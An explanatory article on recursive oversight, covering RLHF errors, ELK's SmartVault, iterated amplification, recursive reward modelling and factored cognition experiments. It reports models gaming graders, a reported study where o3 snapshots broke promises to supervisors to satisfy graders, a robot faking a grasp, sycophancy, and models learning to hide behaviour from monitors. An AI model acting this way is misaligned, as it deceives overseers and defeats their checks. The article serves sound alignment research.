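# Recursive oversight: combining weaker AI systems to learn what a stronger one knows

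## The problem of judging a model that knows more than its judge

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI models that know more than their supervisors. The proposals combine weaker models, which people already trust to some degree, into a better judge of a stronger model, and then repeat the step. They respond to a weakness in ordinary AI training, where developers shape a model's behaviour largely by judging its outputs and can only reward what they recognise as good. The "overseer" is whoever does the judging, which can be a person, another model or both.

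### Training on judgments

A language model first learns to predict text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably teach it to use that knowledge well, so developers train it further on feedback. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked whichever looked more like a backflip. The system used these choices to work out a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour roughly as the person would, and a learning algorithm then adjusted the figure's movements to raise the score. The training took about 900 choices, which the person made in less than an hour, and some 70 hours of simulated practice.

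Language models are trained in much the same way. People rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate the ratings, and training pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also replace some human ratings with ratings from an AI model that applies written principles. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) puts it, RLHF rests on the assumption that raters recognise good performance when they see it. They often do, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, human feedback can also be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed.

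The 2017 project ran into this problem almost immediately. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because someone noticed the trick, the researchers were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

### Errors that a model can learn

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the developer of the Claude models, has a convenient notation for what went wrong. Let R be the reward signal that developers actually have, such as "a human annotator judged this answer correct". Let R* be the signal they would like to have, "this answer is correct", which nobody possesses for the hardest questions. Any reward a model receives is then the sum of two parts:

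R = R* + (R − R*)

Training raises the whole sum R, including the overseer's errors. If those errors are random, a model cannot predict which answers they will favor, so the best way for it to get a high R is still to raise R*. Random errors make training slower and more expensive but don't push it in the wrong direction. Errors that follow a pattern can, because the model can learn which answers they favor.

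Suppose an overseer reliably accepts a fluent but faulty proof and rejects a correct one in an unfamiliar style. The faulty proof has R* = 0 and R = 1, so the error term R − R* is +1. For the correct proof it is −1. A model that understands only mathematics submits the correct proof and scores nothing, while a model that also understands its overseer submits the faulty one and gets full marks. The danger is therefore a model that predicts people well enough to have learned the error term. Anthropic compares this to the case of a student who is tested by a less intelligent teacher and may learn to write answers that earn high grades while knowing that they are flawed.

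A model might still avoid learning some of its overseer's systematic errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. If the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of the feedback, a model may learn that behaviour rather than the overseer's scattered mistakes. But the same tendency makes simple mistakes easier to learn. "Agree with the user", for example, is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward from people who like agreement, which may be why sycophancy is so hard to train away.

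The theory of this problem is more settled than how much damage it does in ordinary RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on reading-comprehension and programming tasks and gave people three to ten minutes to check each output. Over training, human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed and the checkers approved more wrong answers than before.

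In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code. They found that in the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the story. They repaired one of the setups, which also meant switching to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was gaming its reward. Their forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defended the design on the grounds that truncation is common in practice and that real people with limited time cannot check long sources either.

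The critics did not rerun the part with human checkers, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their corrected run removes most of the reason to trust the reported size of the effect, but not the reason to think the incentive exists. It also suggests that the incentive is weaker when both the model and its judge can see the whole story, because telling the truth was a good way to score under those conditions.

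*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives better evidence that models come to track what their graders reward. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Between the two snapshots, the model had become much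 more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and a model needs that sensitivity to exploit R − R*. Ordinary testing could easily miss the change, because a model that aims for the grader's reward and a model that aims at the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

### The SmartVault

The same difficulty arises when people want information from a model. A trained model may have worked out a fact without stating it, which researchers call latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts when the overseer cannot check what it reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

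The SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a camera and machinery too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos the second model rates highly.

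Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video looks perfect, and people approve of it. But the predictor could forecast a diamond on the screen after the theft only by representing, somewhere in its computation, that the plan involves tampering with the camera. In this modest sense, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues think the owners should install more cameras, but they are unwilling to rely on this, since a capable enough planner might defeat the new cameras too. They also dislike a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. They would rather get the information from the predictor, so they propose that developers attach a reporter, an extra component that can read the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the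 diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter's training data has to come from people, who can label only what they understand. The natural plan is to train the reporter on scenes where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and to hope that it keeps answering truthfully when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce at least two quite different reporters. A direct translator translates what the predictor knows into human terms. For instance, the predictor might track what occupies every point in space. The direct translator would then find the points occupied by the diamond and check whether they lie inside the vault. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor knows. It predicts what a person would conclude from watching the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

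| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Overseer's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries it off on camera | No | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief leaves a fake and the overseer misses it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use: tampering that no person could detect | No | None | No | Yes |

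Training adjusts a reporter to reduce the loss, which measures the mismatch between its answers and the labels. When the overseer labels a scene correctly, a reporter that gives the truth and one that gives the overseer's belief both match the label, so they have the same loss. Training therefore can't distinguish them using correct labels alone, however many there are.

Mistaken labels do tell them apart, in the wrong direction. Say the overseer labels 10,000 scenes and gets 100 of them wrong in a way that a good model of the overseer could predict. The direct translator disagrees with 100 labels, because on those scenes it is right. The human simulator disagrees with none. Judged by the loss, the human simulator is simply the better reporter, and training will tend to find it. (Slips that nobody could have predicted cost both reporters equally, just as random errors did in the case of R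 and R*.)

Christiano and colleagues regard bad labels as the easier half of the problem. Developers might get accurate enough labels by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or finding the few odd examples that push training towards the human simulator. They roughly estimate that a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, while one that needs a billion examples requires a rate closer to one in a billion.

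They worry more about the tie. Even perfect labels can't distinguish the two solutions, so the outcome depends on which one the training process happens to favour. It might favour the direct translator, because the predictor has already worked out the scene and translation may be the natural way to use that work. Or it might favour the human simulator, because human reasoning about diamonds may be simpler to copy than a translation from an alien and very detailed picture of the world.

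The SmartVault is a thought experiment that its authors call a caricature, but real models also know more than they state. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured the factual knowledge of three language models by how well different scores ranked possible answers. It compared a score computed from a model's internal state with scores based on its outward behaviour. The internal score revealed more knowledge in every model, with an average relative gap of 40%. That is evidence of latent knowledge about ordinary facts, but it does not establish that the models were simulating anybody, since a fact can fail to reach the output for more mundane reasons.

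### Not knowing, and not being told

An overseer can end up with a false belief about the diamond in two ways that are easy to confuse. The overseer may be unable to work out the answer, or the model may have the answer and not give it.

An overseer can know less than a model because it lacks information the model has, or because it cannot interpret information they share. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines "latent" relative to whoever is asking the question, and gives an example of each case. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed it until 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a good telescope at the right spot and gained information his colleagues lacked. In the other example, a drone sends its operator all the data from its camera and laser scanner, but the operator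 cannot read the scanner's cloud of points, so the drone has a much better idea of what is in front of it.

No one withholds anything in either example. If the drone's software were a direct translator, the operator could simply ask it, without learning anything about laser scanning. A model's failure to report what it knows is therefore a separate problem from the overseer's ignorance, but that ignorance lets it persist, because an overseer who could check the answer would catch the false report and train against it.

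An experiment by Harris and colleagues shows how a reward can keep a model from using an ability it has. They trained a small language model to say whether a user's one-digit addition was correct, using a reward that was often at least as high for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it. After training, the model still accepted about 48% of the wrong sums, the same as before. They trained other copies on the same kind of reward, but with a label added to each prompt describing how suggestible the evaluator was. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, which it never had in training, these copies accepted only about 22% of the wrong sums on average. The results varied widely, and three of the nine runs hardly improved. In the other six, the model could evidently tell right sums from wrong ones, and its answers depended on the evaluator described in the prompt.

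Developers can therefore either improve what the overseer knows, which brings R closer to R*, or look for a recognisable mark of honest answers inside the model. Anthropic lists the second approach as a separate source of hope because the overseer would not need to know the right answer.

A natural way to improve what the overseer knows is to add weaker AI models to it. These models can read a long document that a person has no time for, or search a proof for the step that fails. People have also usually had more time to learn where these models go wrong than where the newest model does. Every predictable mistake the helpers catch shrinks R − R*. Anthropic calls the improved signal R′ and hopes developers can repeat the process to get R″ and so on. In the vault example, better labels mean fewer scenes on which the human simulator outscores the direct translator.

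At best, that makes the two reporters tie again. A reporter can also learn to predict the overseer with all its helpers, much as it would have learned to predict the overseer alone. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that AI assistance works as well as its proponents hope, and still described a case in which the reporter answers falsely. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their argument doesn't show how often a real model trained by a well-assisted overseer would answer falsely.

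## How weaker models are built into a stronger overseer

Recursive oversight, as Anthropic defines it, may use AI assistants trained on a flawed signal R to help produce a better signal, R′. Developers then train the next model on R′, and that model can help produce R″.

Assistants trained on a bad signal, R, might help to make a better one because R is rarely equally bad everywhere. Suppose a programmer can reliably tell whether a 20-line function does its job, but not whether a 5,000-line program does. The programmer's ratings are good enough to train an assistant that checks single functions. The programmer can then run the assistant 250 times, once for every 20 lines, and use the reports to judge the whole program. For long programs, the resulting signal, R′, may be much closer to R* (the signal that rewards only correct work) than the programmer's unaided judgment.

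It may also be wrong in new places. If the programmer always overlooks a certain security flaw in short functions, the assistant will probably learn to overlook it too, and miss it throughout the program. A program can also fail because of how its functions interact, even when each is correct, so somebody has to think of checking the interactions.

Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* gives the simplest version of the idea. Given enough time to think, a weak agent can supervise a slightly smarter one, which can then supervise a smarter one still, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the next agent can be. The weak agent compensates for its lower ability with more effort, and the more detailed schemes are mostly ways of organising that effort.

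### What the term covers

Researchers disagree about what counts as "recursive oversight". Some reserve the term for methods in which weaker models help to oversee a stronger one, but it's unclear whether this covers helpers that are about as strong as the model they help to oversee. A looser definition includes any technique that tries to bootstrap from weak oversight to stronger oversight, however strong the helpers are. Even the looser definition arguably excludes debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, because debate doesn't need an earlier round of training to supply the debaters. "Scalable oversight" is a broader label for research on supervising very capable models, but people use it in so many conflicting ways that some would like to drop it.

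Here, recursive oversight means a method in which the overseer includes models weaker than the one it oversees, and the overseen model can then help in the next round. Debate alone doesn't meet this definition, but an overseer can use debate as a tool, so findings about debate are still relevant.

### Iterated amplification

The central example is iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano proposed. It alternates between two steps. Amplification makes a more capable overseer by letting a person or model consult many copies of a weaker model. Distillation trains a single model to reproduce what this slow, amplified overseer does. If H is the person and Aₙ is the model after n rounds, then, as *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* sets it out, each new model comes from the one before it:

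Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's proposal, illustrates the loop with a personal assistant:

1. H trains A₀ to imitate how H would do an assistant's job, such as writing emails and putting together a schedule. A₀ can do nothing that H cannot, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies at once.
2. H takes on a client's requests with the copies' help. One copy finds a time for the weekly team meeting, another works out what to order for lunch and another balances the client's budget. H combines their answers. This whole arrangement is Amplify(H, A₀). It costs more than A₀ alone, but makes better decisions.
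3. Developers train A₁ to give quickly the answers that the arrangement gave slowly.
4. H starts again with copies of A₁, and this improved arrangement becomes the overseer for A₂.

The same person, H, stays in charge throughout, and only the helpers change. In the summary, A₀ starts close to human ability, but the loop can also start from a model with no useful abilities. H then ignores its answers and works alone, so the first round of distillation trains a model to imitate H.

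The summary compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves immediately. A search procedure runs the network many times to look further ahead and find better moves, and the network is then trained to suggest those moves directly. The search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. Go's rules determine who won, which provides an outside check on how good the search is. No such rule exists for being a good personal assistant, so the only standard is the one implicit in how H divides up the requests and weighs the answers. If H does this badly, nothing outside the loop will correct it.

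### What distillation saves

If H splits a question into four subquestions, a helper splits each of those into four more, and so on for five levels of splitting, the bottom level holds 4⁵ = 1,024 questions. Each question above that level also needs a person or model to split it and combine the results, so the full tree takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 calls.

Distillation makes it unnecessary to run the full tree. To make a training example in any round, H asks the current model four subquestions and combines the answers, which takes five calls. The current model has already learned to imitate a smaller tree.

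| Model | Calls to make one training answer | Calls in the tree that the model stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 1 | 1 |
| A₁ | 5 | 5 |
| A₂ | 5 | 21 |
| A₃ | 5 | 85 |
| A₄ | 5 | 341 |
| A₅ | 5 | 1,365 |

If each round uses 10,000 training questions, the five rounds after A₀ take 250,000 calls. Running the full tree for 10,000 questions would take 13.65 million calls. After training, A₅ answers a question in one call. Another level would roughly quadruple the tree but add only one round of training.

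The saving depends on A₅ giving the answers that the tree would have given, and it surely doesn't do this by carrying out all 1,365 steps internally. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write that the learned procedure will generally not mirror the decomposition, which serves only to generate training data. They count this as an advantage, since splitting a problem into independent pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it. But it also makes an answer harder for an overseer to check, because someone suspicious of the full tree's answer could look for the mistake in its subquestions, whereas A₅ gives an answer without any subquestions to read.

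Adding levels forever leads to an idealised limit called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a perfect imitation of themselves, which can consult another such imitation, and so on without end. No one can build such a system, but it gives a fairly precise meaning to "what a person would conclude with unlimited help". A version that can be built has to use a trained model's predictions instead of the perfect imitation, so it can be no more capable than that model. It may well be less capable, particularly if the person is cautious about which questions to ask and which answers to believe.

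### Copying the overseer or pleasing it

Distillation can work by imitation or by reward. In the imitation version, developers repeatedly train a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person who answers questions with access to M. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification. In the reward version, Amp(M) scores M's answers, and developers train M to score highly.

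In the reward version, a model trained for high scores can gain by finding answers that fool the overseer. In the imitation version, the model gains nothing by doing this, because its target is the answer the overseer would have given without it. A comment beneath *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* argues that the imitation version is therefore safe and the reward version is not. If H consults two copies in each round and the first model contributes nothing, then Aₙ is basically imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After five rounds, that is 31 people, who may be mistaken but aren't trying to trick anyone.

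Imitation can also keep M from reporting its latent knowledge, though. Suppose M learned enough engineering during pretraining to work out that a bridge will fail, while H and all the helpers would conclude that it is sound. The imitation target is then "sound", so if training works as intended, M learns to give that answer and becomes a human simulator. This was less of a concern in the original scheme, because the learner was supposed to get its abilities from the amplified overseer, which would therefore remain more capable than the learner. Current language models learn a great deal from text before any overseer is involved, and some of what they learn may be beyond every combination of weaker helpers.

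*An overview of 11 proposals* also considers a variant meant to guard against a model that goes wrong in ways its answers don't reveal. In this variant, Amp(M) not only supplies answers for M to copy but also oversees M during training, whenever the target changes. Amp(M) would then need some way to examine M beyond reading its answers.

### Helpers that evaluate

Recursive reward modelling uses the helpers to judge work instead of doing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start with the usual method, in which a reward model learns from a user's feedback and then trains an agent. When a task is too complicated for the user to evaluate alone, an agent from the previous round helps. The user's assisted judgments train a new reward model, which trains the next agent. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that the feedback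 at each level relies on the level below, down to a first agent that learned from human feedback alone. At every level, either the reward model or the agent might also behave deceptively.

An example from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei shows how this differs from amplification. A city wants to know which of two transit system designs is better. Under iterated amplification, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more in total and what risks each carries. Helpers could split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption, then look for comparable projects to estimate each. H decides how much each consideration matters, and the next model learns to make the final comparison itself.

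Under recursive reward modelling, the next model could design the transit system. Helpers would make much the same estimates of cost, usefulness and risk, but for a person scoring the model's design. The model could then produce a design that neither the person nor the helpers would have thought of, but also one with faults they would never think to look for.

Leike and colleagues base the scheme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. Unlike a transit plan, a bare "yes" gives the evaluator almost nothing to check, so judging it is about as hard as answering the question. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

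Leike and colleagues exempt questions like the main one in the SmartVault, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Asking for an explanation might help there, but only if the overseer could follow it and tell whether it was false. They present their scheme as a research direction whose success is "not guaranteed", and aim for new systems that are more aligned than existing ones, not for complete trust.

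### The first experiments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. One used a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another position in the list. The model had to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, with k as high as 63. The decomposition splits these k steps into two equal halves, with one step left over if k is odd. For example, "Where is x after 13 steps?" becomes a question about six steps from x, a second about six steps from the result, and one lookup in the list. The other puzzles involved tracing a variable through a chain of definitions, adding up the values that match a pattern, finding which labelled group a point belongs to, and measuring the shortest route through a network.

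The part of the human, H, went to a hand-written algorithm. OpenAI explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that using an actual person would introduce complications. Four processes then ran side by side:

- H answered sample questions by posing subquestions to the model, X, and combining its replies.
- A second model, H′, learned from these transcripts to predict how H splits questions and combines answers.
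- H′ worked with X to answer many more questions.
- X trained on the answers that this partnership produced.

X began by answering at random. It first learned the questions that H could answer without help, and could then help H with slightly harder ones. It eventually learned to solve all five kinds of puzzle, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but far less supervision. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required H's input between 6,000 times (for the chains of definitions) and 24,000 times (for the shortest routes).

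In the shortest-route puzzle, the decomposition doesn't always make the question easier. To find the first step from x towards y, the algorithm asks X the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking one of x's neighbours at random. It discards any candidate that isn't next to x, and if two remain, it uses X's estimates of distance to choose between them. X's guesses are poor at first, but the procedure improves them slightly, and X then learns from the improved answers. Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification needs only a slight improvement. If ten copies of X working together do just 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from their combined answers.

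X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of difficulty, since each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. These errors could matter much more in a task where they are hard to notice.

The experiment is good evidence that the loop can be stable and efficient without an outside score to guide it. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The decomposition rules were known to be sound, and the lookups always returned the truth. X also started out knowing nothing, so it had no knowledge of its own to withhold, and the experiment could not have distinguished a direct translator from a human simulator.

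Three years later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to fine-tune the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this quickly without reading the whole book because, at later stages, they worked from the model's earlier summaries. The results were usually sensible, and for about 5% of the books they matched the quality of human-written summaries.

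This is closer to what recursive oversight is for, since people were supervising a task that would have taken them many hours to judge unaided. They also faced a realistic problem, because a person comparing higher-level summaries couldn't know about a crucial scene that the model had left out of a low-level one. The decomposition was fixed and followed the order of the text, which suits a novel better than, say, a disputed scientific question.

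### What developers plan

A version of this idea, called "amplified oversight", is central to Google DeepMind's safety strategy. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they want to use AI capabilities for oversight instead of relying on people alone. Developers would first improve the oversight, then use it to guide the model's behaviour. They would also work out which situations the training has to cover for the model to behave well in general. One failure they want to prevent is an AI system confidently giving answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny, which is a larger-scale version of the human simulator's failure in the SmartVault.

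Shah and colleagues also plan for the possibility that amplified oversight fails. As a second line of defence, developers would treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit its access and monitor what it does. The paper cautions that developers may want to avoid training a model against its monitor, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Recursive oversight runs into this problem because it depends on turning the helpers' judgments into a training signal. Once a helper's verdicts become part of R′, training rewards the model for satisfying that helper, so the helper's later approval is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. A developer might have to keep some helpers' verdicts out of training entirely to have an independent check.

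The plan relies on AI progress being roughly continuous, meaning that a gradual increase in computing power and research effort doesn't produce a sudden leap in general ability. Shah and colleagues allow that progress may become very fast in calendar time, but if one generation is enormously more capable than the last, helpers from the earlier generation are of little use for overseeing it. They plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. Other researchers draw a similar boundary. They are reasonably optimistic about using such methods on models at or somewhat above human level, but sceptical that the methods would work for arbitrarily powerful ones.

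Anthropic treats recursive oversight as an open research problem on which researchers have already done substantial work. It lists the approach alongside weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it outperforms the weaker model. The two can work together, since a better overseer produces better labels, which the strong model then has to improve on less.

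### The argument in six premises

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* names three properties that its scheme seems to need. Amplification must preserve alignment, distillation must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities by delegating to AI assistants. None of these says what happens when the new model already knows something that the amplified overseer does not. To use recursive oversight for learning what a strong model knows, one has to add that case, and the full argument then needs six premises:

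1. Hard questions can be split into easier ones that weaker models can answer. In its most ambitious form, this means that a sufficiently able person with unlimited time, memory and similarly able assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.
2. Weak models can check work that they could not have produced. Recursive reward modelling leans on this premise most heavily, since its helpers judge the stronger model's work.
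3. Combining weak models adds accuracy. Four helpers that all make the same mistake are no better than one, however many subquestions they answer between them.
4. Trustworthiness carries over from each round to the next. This matters most in nested oversight, where each overseen model becomes the overseer of a stronger one. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that an agent may be trustworthy only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power, as a spam filter is while it cannot send messages. A new model would have to be trustworthy on its own wider range of tasks, and not merely on those of its predecessor.
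5. The combined overseer can come to know what the strong model knows. Splitting and checking might greatly improve the overseer and still leave it unable to discover that the diamond is gone.
6. A model trained on the overseer's verdicts reports what it knows. Accurate verdicts don't guarantee this, because a direct translator and a human simulator can both match them. Conversely, a model might generalise towards honesty even when the overseer knows less than it does, in which case this premise could hold where the fifth fails.

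## Whether hard questions can be split into easier ones

The first premise of recursive oversight concerns decomposition. A decomposition of a question Q is a set of subquestions, q₁ to qₖ, and a rule C for combining their answers. It is useful to an overseer only under certain conditions:

- Correct answers to all the subquestions, combined by C, give a correct answer to Q.
- Each subquestion is easy enough for a weaker model.
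- Each subquestion is self-contained, so a model can answer it without knowing anything about Q.
- Somebody can actually find the subquestions and the rule.

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, illustrate self-containment with a hard physics problem. Someone answering a subquestion would never have seen the problem and might not know that it was about physics. Members of an ordinary team, by contrast, usually know what they are working on.

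### What splits and what doesn't

Sorting a list meets all the conditions. Suppose the list is 7, 2, 9, 4 and the helpers can only say which of two numbers is smaller. One helper orders the first half as 2, 7, and another orders the second half as 4, 9. To combine the halves, a helper repeatedly compares the first number left in each and takes the smaller one. The helper takes 2 over 4, then 4 over 7, then 7 over 9. The result is 2, 4, 7, 9, after five comparisons in total. A million numbers would take about 20 levels of halving and at most about 20 million comparisons, but no helper would need to look at more than two numbers. Adding up evidence can be split just as well. To count the frosts in a century of weather records, a hundred helpers can each count one year.

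Other tasks can be split only after someone has understood the whole. A participant in Goldhaber and Evans's project remembered a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Any competent programmer could write that test in ten minutes without seeing the rest of the problem, but someone first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test.

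Tasks that rely on trained intuition are the hardest to split. An experienced radiologist may see at a glance that a shadow on an X-ray is probably a tumour but be unable to explain why. People who have never studied an X-ray could divide the image into squares and ask each other about every square, and still not know which shadows matter.

### The Hessian-free optimisation challenge

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubted that Christiano's scheme could work, described a system made of many copies of an agent that is clever but has learned only arithmetic. Each copy runs for one day, which is long enough for it to learn algebra, and then stops. He asked how the scheme could get such a system to invent Hessian-free optimisation.

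Hessian-free optimisation is a way of training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters by following the slope of its error. This method also uses the curvature of the error, which is given by a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. For a network with a million parameters, the table has a trillion entries, so the method extracts the information required without writing the table out. Yudkowsky picked it because it has no good everyday metaphor. Thinking about acceleration can give someone who knows no calculus a feel for second derivatives, but he saw no comparison that would let that person design something with Hessian-free optimisation.

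The agents could still produce the method by carrying out the steps of a program they didn't understand, as a clerk might with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky ruled this out because the intelligence would then be in the program, and the agents couldn't judge what it was doing. He argued separately that a system made of trustworthy parts isn't necessarily trustworthy. He was more hopeful about a civilisation of able people with long lives. But the scheme needs many examples of each worker's behaviour, and it's much easier to collect examples of a day's work than of a month's.

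Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a serious limit, since he expected people, even those working in short stretches, to reach good enough answers eventually. The system therefore only has to match what a person could work out over a very long time, not reproduce a genius's sudden insight. He thought the real disagreement was about how decomposable thinking is, and he wanted to settle it by trying simple tasks on which his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed. Inventing Hessian-free optimisation couldn't serve as a test in 2018, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. A strong model that invented such a method alone wouldn't settle the matter either, since the challenge is about what weaker agents can do together.

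Defenders of amplification also argue, more specifically, that short-lived workers can divide up anything that people can write down formally. One worker might keep track of condition A and another of condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both" without unpacking either. On this view, a mathematician's intuition is mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach. Distillation makes it acceptable for amplification to be slow. Search can similarly replace flashes of insight, with some workers proposing solutions more or less at random and others evaluating them.

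This answer depends heavily on the evaluators. A big enough search may find a proposal that scores well by exploiting their weaknesses, so evaluation would also have to split securely into small pieces. It's also unclear how much scientific understanding one worker can pass to the next. If a scientist needs a week to absorb what others have done, one who exists for only a week will have no time to add to it.

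The defenders concede that splitting a question can't recover trained intuition, such as what a radiologist learned from thousands of X-rays, and that the helpers would have to gather that knowledge again. They reply that amplification was meant to produce a good way of learning from data, not facts about the world from nothing, so helpers with an archive of X-rays and diagnoses could work out for themselves which shadows matter.

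That is a reasonable defence of amplification as a way to build capable systems, but it is less reassuring for an overseer who wants to know what a particular strong model knows. Much of what a language model learned from its training text may resemble the radiologist's skill, and weaker helpers would have to redo much of that learning before they could check the model's answers independently.

### Programmers in ten-minute turns

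Researchers soon began testing these ideas on people, under the name "factored cognition". From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans worked with the research organisation Ought on an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams started 40 problems and solved four.

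Some players spent their whole turn reading. One opened a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. The longest chain, on the problem Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Although the error was only one line, a player had to understand both the problem and the program to recognise it.

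These results are limited evidence against decomposition. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got no more time than one person might have needed. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The players were also inexperienced at working this way. On the Prize Strings problem, they quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer, and some players invented labels to show their successors which notes to skip. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient at such problems than individuals.

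A relay is also a poor imitation of amplification, because every player saw the original problem and all the earlier players' notes, whereas a helper in an amplification tree should see only one small question.

### Judging a film review one step at a time

Ought (2020) used trees of claims instead. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that could be true or false, provided the expert was at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then argued for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

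Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 trees of subclaims and quotations. Judges classified 55% of claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw the full tree. Calling every claim false would have been correct 51% of the time. Ought chose the cut-offs for each version after seeing the data, and other cut-offs give accuracies between 55% and 67% for the full tree. The results therefore don't show whether full trees were better than quotations alone.

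With the most favourable settings, the full trees accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving falsehoods could tolerate those wrong rejections, but they make the method not very useful.

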